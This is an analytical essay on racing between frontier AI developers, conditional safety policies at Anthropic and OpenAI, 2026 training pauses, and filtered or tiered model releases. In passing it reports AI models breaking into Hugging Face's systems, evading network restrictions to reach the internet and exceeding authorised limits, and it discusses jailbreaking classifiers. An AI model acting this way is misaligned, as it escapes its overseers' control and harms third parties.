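Adding developers makes the race faster. In the same model, two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With four or five developers, the share rises to 95% and the probability to 81%.

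Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

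Competitive pressure may be one reason executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Leading companies may also want protection from new competitors, as critics suspect, and either motive would lead a company to ask for the same law.

Extra money may improve safety when there are few competitors, UChicago Harris reports, because firms can afford to spend on both safety and capability. A rich developer with few rivals could therefore be safer than a poor one, even though both want to win.

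*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that cut safety precautions to finish first. In the model, additional teams and greater hostility between them could both increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill.

### Can one developer slow the others?

Gan finds that one developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would bring. If the developer instead limits its share to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

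When one developer slows down, its rivals might not slow down at all. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the value of an ordinary surviving business. With three developers, the dividing line is a ratio of three to one. Gan's baseline is exactly on that line, so the others don't change speed if one developer slows down slightly. UChicago Harris describes a more encouraging result from the other model, in which competitors slow down in response to a credible commitment. Restraint can spread in both models, but only Gan's gives the size of the effect, which is small.

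Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because their two developers can continually observe and respond to each other. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety improves at a fixed rate that is slower than full-speed development. There is no risk until one developer gets ahead of what safety research can handle. From then on, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model also includes profits during the race, which grow with a developer's own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

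Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development, α the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The result depends on λ, a single number for how dangerous a full race would be:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into racing or into a safe pace.
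- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace can last and permanent racing cannot.

In one of the paper's examples, g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, so both developers would be better off at a safe pace. But if its rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing. It races because it expects its rival to, as in the second version of the payoff table.

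Some of the disagreement with Gan probably arises because developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the entire takeoff, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or respond to one that speeds up. Real companies can do both if they know what their rivals are doing.

Developers often don't know how advanced their rivals' models are, because a developer can have a much stronger model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a developer can't see a rival's new model until the rival deploys it. A longer delay before deployment gives a cheating developer more time to build a lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, developers keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

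If a developer withholds its top model for safety reasons and keeps it secret, rivals may suspect it has a lead and speed up. The developer can avoid this by publishing what the model can do without selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. But in their model, each team chooses its safety precautions only once. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, and it has no later chance to respond to a rival's restraint with its own. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers can adjust their plans afterwards.

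### Open publication and safety audits

Gan finds one other policy that would slow developers to the same pace as a common rule. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, because they would all work from the same knowledge. Each finding would also speed up everyone equally, so each developer would face the same tradeoff between speed and danger as the whole industry.

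In practice, developers fall well short of complete openness. They publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish. Releasing a model's weights is not enough either, because the weights need not reveal how the developer trained it. The theoretical model also covers only the danger of AI with goals that its developers did not intend. It leaves out misuse, although complete openness would help attackers as well as competitors.

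Safety audits reduce risk less without a limit on development speed. In September 2026, five frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. Even if audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because developers would race harder under the safer conditions. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement.

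A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit, and the model may underestimate it. When its racing developers put 25% of their computing power into safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for serving customers. A real company could hardly do that for long, because it needs revenue to pay for its chips. The model also does not cover how well the Accord's audits would work, or whether they would raise safety spending.

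### What people do when they fall behind

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. There is less evidence about how developers actually behave. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at no more than 10% with realistic countermeasures. These estimates are informed opinions and do not show how competitors behave.

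*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose everything earned in the game if a setback occurred. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

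The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers made in advance, which were that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

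The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move best predicted a participant's choice. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds of a participant choosing the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

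The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose the safe option, the one further behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this result was barely significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

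Much of this may not apply to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm competitors and the public. A frontier developer also employs safety staff and lawyers, answers to regulators, and has its reputation and far more than £2 at stake. The tendency to copy a rival's risky move seems more likely to carry over than the effect of falling behind, since companies watch their competitors closely. This is a guess until someone tests it on the people who make release decisions.

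### Can safety win customers?

Competition could also raise safety standards. A bank that lets a model handle its customers' records has good reason to pay more for one that resists manipulation and behaves predictably. Suppose worried customers move $5 billion of business from a developer that releases early to a rival that waits. In the first payoff table, the early developer would then earn $8 billion instead of $13 billion, and the one that waited would earn $10 billion instead of $5 billion. Waiting would be the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did.

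Whether this happens depends on what customers will pay for. They have an obvious interest in preventing leaks of their own data and errors in their own software, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital. Competition should therefore do more for reliability and data protection than for preventing misuse, which is the purpose of many restrictions on top models.

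Anthropic presents itself as careful, and its number of large customers has grown quickly. But those customers were also buying some of the most capable models available, so their spending does not show what they would pay for safety alone. Their reactions to particular safeguards are more informative. Fable 5's data-retention rule put some customers off, and the US Department of War objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. A fairer test of whether safety helps sales would compare two models with similar abilities and prices but different safeguards.

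## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer that fears losing ground to competitors can make its safety commitments depend on what they do. For example, it might commit to delay training a stronger model only while it is well ahead, or only if its rivals delay too. An unconditional commitment, such as not training a stronger model until its safeguards are good enough, applies whatever competitors do. Conditional commitments are easier to keep, but they let a developer go ahead for reasons unrelated to whether its own model is safe.

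OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its policy in April 2025. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with conditional commitments in February 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, around dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that the company accepted it would have to pause training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

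The 2025 version also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Readers have since disagreed about whether the pledge was ever unconditional. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had presented it as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports this commenter's view, describing the old policy as a promise to keep the risks of Anthropic's models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same.

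The pledge ended on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do, so a pause by one company might achieve little.

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, discusses a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The decision also left much room for judgement. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

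### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include maintaining protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also sets public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

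The recommendations for the industry are stricter than what Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. For example, before using a model that can automate AI research, a developer should have a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use the model, or steal its weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

The policy obliges Anthropic to delay only models it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet this second test if AI tools are merely keeping overall progress from slowing.

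| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
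| A competitor is close or ahead, and at least one cannot make that argument or the evidence is unclear | Nothing that requires a delay |

The last row follows from the other two, and it describes the conditions under which developers are most likely to race. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, well ahead of everyone else, but has to wait because it cannot show that the model is safe. In June, a rival with poor safeguards is about to finish a similar model. Anthropic no longer has to wait, even though its own model is as dangerous as it was in March.

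Anthropic's duty to wait while it is ahead may rarely apply. The policy does not define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Dario Amodei has said that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when nothing obliges it to. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. The case for proceeding may rest largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If so, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself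 with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

These checks make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It has two main levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

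Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more guarded, stating that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

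OpenAI's clause applies after a competitor has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's duty to wait can end because a competitor is about to build something. OpenAI also promises to stay stricter than the competitor it cites, though its safeguards may still be poor if that competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no such promise for the case in the last row of the table.

More seriously, OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

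OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to two events: OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

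Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to satisfy the law. Anthropic deals with the definitions in California's AI safety law in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI did the same in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). This separation probably makes it easier for both companies to relax their voluntary promises without breaking a legal one.

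### Is a lone pause pointless?

Anthropic's case for conditional commitments has four steps:

1. If a careful developer pauses alone, its competitors overtake it.
2. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
3. The careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A lone pause therefore fails to make the world safer, and may make it more dangerous.

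Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

Whether competitors overtake a developer that pauses depends mostly on how long it pauses. If leading developers are a few months apart, one of them could lose its position by pausing for six months, but probably not by pausing for two weeks. OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, but by November it had still built GPT-6.2 Astra, which it discusses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The risk of being overtaken therefore supports an exception for long pauses much better than one for short delays.

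The developer who takes the lead also won't necessarily be less careful. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic was right, OpenAI's pause gave an advantage to a more careful competitor. OpenAI might disagree, since each developer has little inside information about its rivals' safety and a commercial reason to judge it harshly.

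The third step is weaker than it looks, partly because of Amodei's own writing. He argues that Anthropic improves the industry through a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz uses this concession against him and argues that trying to lead also pushes others to build superintelligence faster.

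A developer that falls far behind would still struggle to study the newest dangers, and it would eventually run short of money. But this applies mainly to developers that stop training, because one that finishes a model and withholds it from sale can keep studying it.

Whether a lone pause reduces risk depends on the danger. If two companies have models that are equally good at writing cyberattacks, and one sells its model with weak safeguards, attackers lose little when the other withholds its model, because they can use the one on sale. A lone pause can do more to prevent accidents with a developer's own models. The incidents that led OpenAI to stop training in 2026 involved its own unreleased models, so stopping removed that source of danger regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. In Gan's model, too, one developer's restraint lowered the probability of catastrophe, though by much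 less than a common rule would.

The argument is therefore strongest when a developer is considering a long pause to prevent misuse and has good evidence that its closest rivals are less careful. Anthropic's policy releases it from the duty to delay in many other cases, including when the main danger is an accident with its own model.

### If every developer cites the others

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, none can show that its model is safe, and all three have adopted Anthropic's current policy. None of them has to wait, because none has a clear lead or evidence that the others are safe, and each can truthfully cite the other two as its reason for continuing. The old pledge, leaving aside its exception, would have required all three to stop.

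If two of the three developers build strong safeguards, the third has to match them, because all its competitors can show that their models are safe. But the first two are not bound in this way to maintain their own safeguards, because each still has one competitor that cannot show this. A single careless developer near the frontier is therefore enough to release all the others from this obligation.

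The policy could also encourage caution, because if every developer but one is careful and can prove it, the last one must match their precautions or wait. Conditional commitments can therefore support either a careful industry or a careless one, as in the second version of the payoff table, where each developer does best by copying the other.

To reach the careful outcome, developers need evidence about what competitors are doing, and they mostly lack it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it had to decide on its September pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Outside evaluators could supply some of this evidence. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with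 four firms*. Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators are getting the full employee-like access that developers promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

The best reply to the objection is that unconditional pledges may not stop anyone either. Anthropic could amend its pledge whenever its board agreed, and it replaced the pledge after 29 months. It had loosened smaller rules before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because it said the old deadline encouraged rushed testing. The extension may well have been sensible, but competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, even if the text contains no conditions.

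A conditional policy may also make a developer more honest. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The company can be more candid about this than before because the admission no longer commits it to stopping. This gives the public better warning of the risk, but the policy does less to restrain the company.

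Amodei has made one promise that does not depend on competitors, which is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise that situation, or to stop if it did. The promise would also apply only in an extreme case, and Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

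### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, but only one of these decisions clearly followed from a published rule.

| Decision | Duration | Did an incident prompt it? | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August | Until it had stronger safeguards | No, test results did | Yes |
| OpenAI paused some frontier training after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | Yes | Only in part |
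| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September | 11 days | Yes | OpenAI presented it as a choice |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | No, internal tests did | OpenAI cited its safety standards |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No, according to Anthropic | No |

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's development because its framework required it to. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what the delay cost, because the company had not announced a release date. The delay was probably short, since OpenAI began giving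 selected customers access on September 3, but the framework did change what the company did during the model's development.

The pause after the Hugging Face breach overlapped with this slowdown. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to its account of Astra's development. It restarted its largest planned run on August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout. OpenAI said the measures had caused great cost and delay to its research, but published no figure.

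The safeguards OpenAI added may slow its research more than the pauses did. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all its research and OpenAI had no spare chips, it would get about a sixth less done each year. The August and September pauses together lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and the August pause covered only part of its training.

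The September stop was broader: OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in late November the company cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common safety standards. The disadvantage is plausible, but OpenAI did not quantify it and was using it to argue for limits on its competitors. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to competitors, since another uncontrolled model could have led to lawsuits and regulation. California did sue OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

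OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided not to release it. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI said in November that it held back such models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then it had GPT-6.2 Astra, so withholding one version had not stopped work on the next. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the sales it lost.

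Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of restraint without an immediate cause. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to better protect the model's weights and improve its behavior. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, though it followed months of security incidents across the industry.

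Nothing in Anthropic's policy required the delay, and its competitors had not agreed to match it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The same article reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also bars new models that advance the frontier from helping to build their successors for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic could end them without amending its policy.

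Anthropic was unusually well placed to afford this, because its share sale had taken place less than two weeks before the announcement.

The delay was still in force at the start of December, and its commercial cost will not appear until the postponed model would otherwise have gone on sale. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for only slightly longer. He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

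## Restricted versions, vetted customers and staged release

A developer that doesn't want to sell a finished model to everyone can limit what the model does, who may use it, or when each group gets it. Any of these limits lets the developer earn some revenue from the model, but some risk remains.

| Option | Revenue it keeps | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A public version with filters | Most sales, except to people whose harmless work the filters block | Someone gets past the filters |
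| A less restricted version for vetted customers | Sales to a small group with specialised needs | An approved customer misuses the model, or a thief steals its login |
| Vetted customers first, the public later | Little at first, and the rest later if rivals haven't caught up | The same as for any public release, minus the weaknesses that defenders repaired in the meantime |
| A product that returns only finished results, such as a repaired piece of code | Sales of that product | A customer submits code that belongs to someone else |
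| Sales only in some countries or to some nationalities | Sales to the permitted group | Misuse by people inside that group, or by outsiders with false identities |

Developers often combine these options. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading companies were converging on, because it lets them control their most dangerous models and still earn money from them.

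### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially limited access to a vetted group of 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

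The purpose was to give defenders a head start in finding and repairing the worst flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. The value of a longer head start therefore depends on how much defenders can speed up repairs.

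The programme brought in little money. Even if the partners had paid full price for all $100 million of usage, the total would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Willison described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, so restricting it because of its hacking ability also kept other customers from using it for unrelated work, such as difficult spreadsheets.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations. It said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough.

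The two statements can be reconciled, although Anthropic changed its position quickly. The first announcement described the challenge as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. Anthropic then gave up precision to release the model sooner, and at launch it claimed only that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, conceding that they blocked more than it would have liked.

### One model sold as two

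Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Vetted defenders get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access with the biology filters removed and the cybersecurity filters left on.

The filters make little difference for most work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. The gap between their November successors was smaller on a test of scientific research, where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable.

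Fable uses the same underlying model as the version Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, so a universal jailbreak of Fable would give its user much of what those customers get. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a programme that paid for successful attempts, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent such jailbreaks entirely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them widely.

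### Safety margins and false alarms

Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin, meaning they block many requests that are probably harmless. This margin also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that barely gets a request past the classifiers will usually work only for the harmless requests inside it. To get seriously dangerous help, an attacker needs a trick that works on requests the classifiers detect much more easily.

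An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones in a day:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 1 in 12 | 1 in 52 |

Even with the narrow margin, most blocked requests are harmless because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. The wide margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 444 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

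Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the nine requests would have caused. If each false alarm costs the user and the developer a combined $1, stopping one more harmful request costs $444. If one such request in a thousand would have led to an attack causing $10 million of damage, stopping each one prevents an average of $10,000 of damage, far more than it costs. But the money is wasted if the attacker can get the same answer from another company's model.

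In the example, the wide margin blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests, but a person who makes ten requests in a session has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5 was similar, with more than 95% of sessions passing without any intervention. The alarms aren't spread evenly across users, so a biologist at launch could hardly use the model for work, while a novelist may never see an alarm.

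Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The broad block therefore protected against misuse and also let Anthropic start earning money from other users sooner.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, but businesses that connect through the API have to set up this rerouting themselves. A student with a simple question may not notice the difference, but customers with hard problems lose the extra ability they pay more for Fable to get.

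A better classifier can reduce false alarms without weakening the margin's protection. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted biology questions and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The same reduction would cut the wide margin's 5,000 false alarms in the example to 750, fewer than the narrow margin produces.

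A developer can also block fewer requests by loosening its rules. Anthropic told users of its coding product to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Part of the expected drop comes from letting the model search for software vulnerabilities, the task at issue in the jailbreak report that led to the June order. The model still may not write exploits. Better accuracy also contributes to the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say how much is due to each change.

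### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works, or divide a hacking campaign among several accounts. Anthropic retains conversations with its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, which lets it look for such patterns. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that employees cannot read these conversations by default, that a small group may review flagged ones, and that all access is logged.

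This policy took effect on June 9, three days before the government's order, so the order cannot have created the terms that the Financial Times attributes to the Trump administration. Officials could have asked for them earlier.

Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The policy affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic deletes their prompts and answers instead of storing them. It overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Banks and law firms often face strict rules on who may see their information, and adding a company that stores it can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. These businesses could keep using older models on the old terms, but not the newest one.

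Anthropic gave way less than three months later, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Under this system, customers' data stays in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's software checks it for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design it. Competition probably mattered too. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' data.

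The new system moves work and responsibility to the customer. When the software detects something suspicious, it alerts the customer, and no one at Anthropic reads the conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must employ people to handle the alerts. This should work well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the employer wants to know, but it works less well if the people receiving the alerts are the ones misusing the model.

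The temporary arrangement is harder to justify on safety grounds. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with no data retention. Anthropic had justified the 30-day rule by arguing that checking each conversation separately and then deleting it is not enough, and it named stolen business logins as one of the threats. A large bank is an unlikely attacker, so the added risk may be small. But Anthropic relaxed the safeguard before its replacement was generally available, and customers were still waiting for it in early December.

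### Limited releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used similar tiers in May 2026, offering a public model with standard restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group, according to The Machine Herald (2026).

The GPT-5.6 preview that the government requested in June restricted access to the whole model rather than filtering certain uses. OpenAI objected to making such previews the default. A preview loses more sales per day than a filter, since customers who want help with accounting have to wait along with those who want help with exploits. It can also catch problems that a filter would miss, because testers don't need to know in advance which abilities are dangerous. OpenAI's delay lasted only until July.

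OpenAI set a short delay before the public release of GPT-6 Astra and a lasting limit on what the public version would do. It said paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days of the first selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in that field. Most customers could therefore buy Astra almost immediately, much as they could buy Fable.

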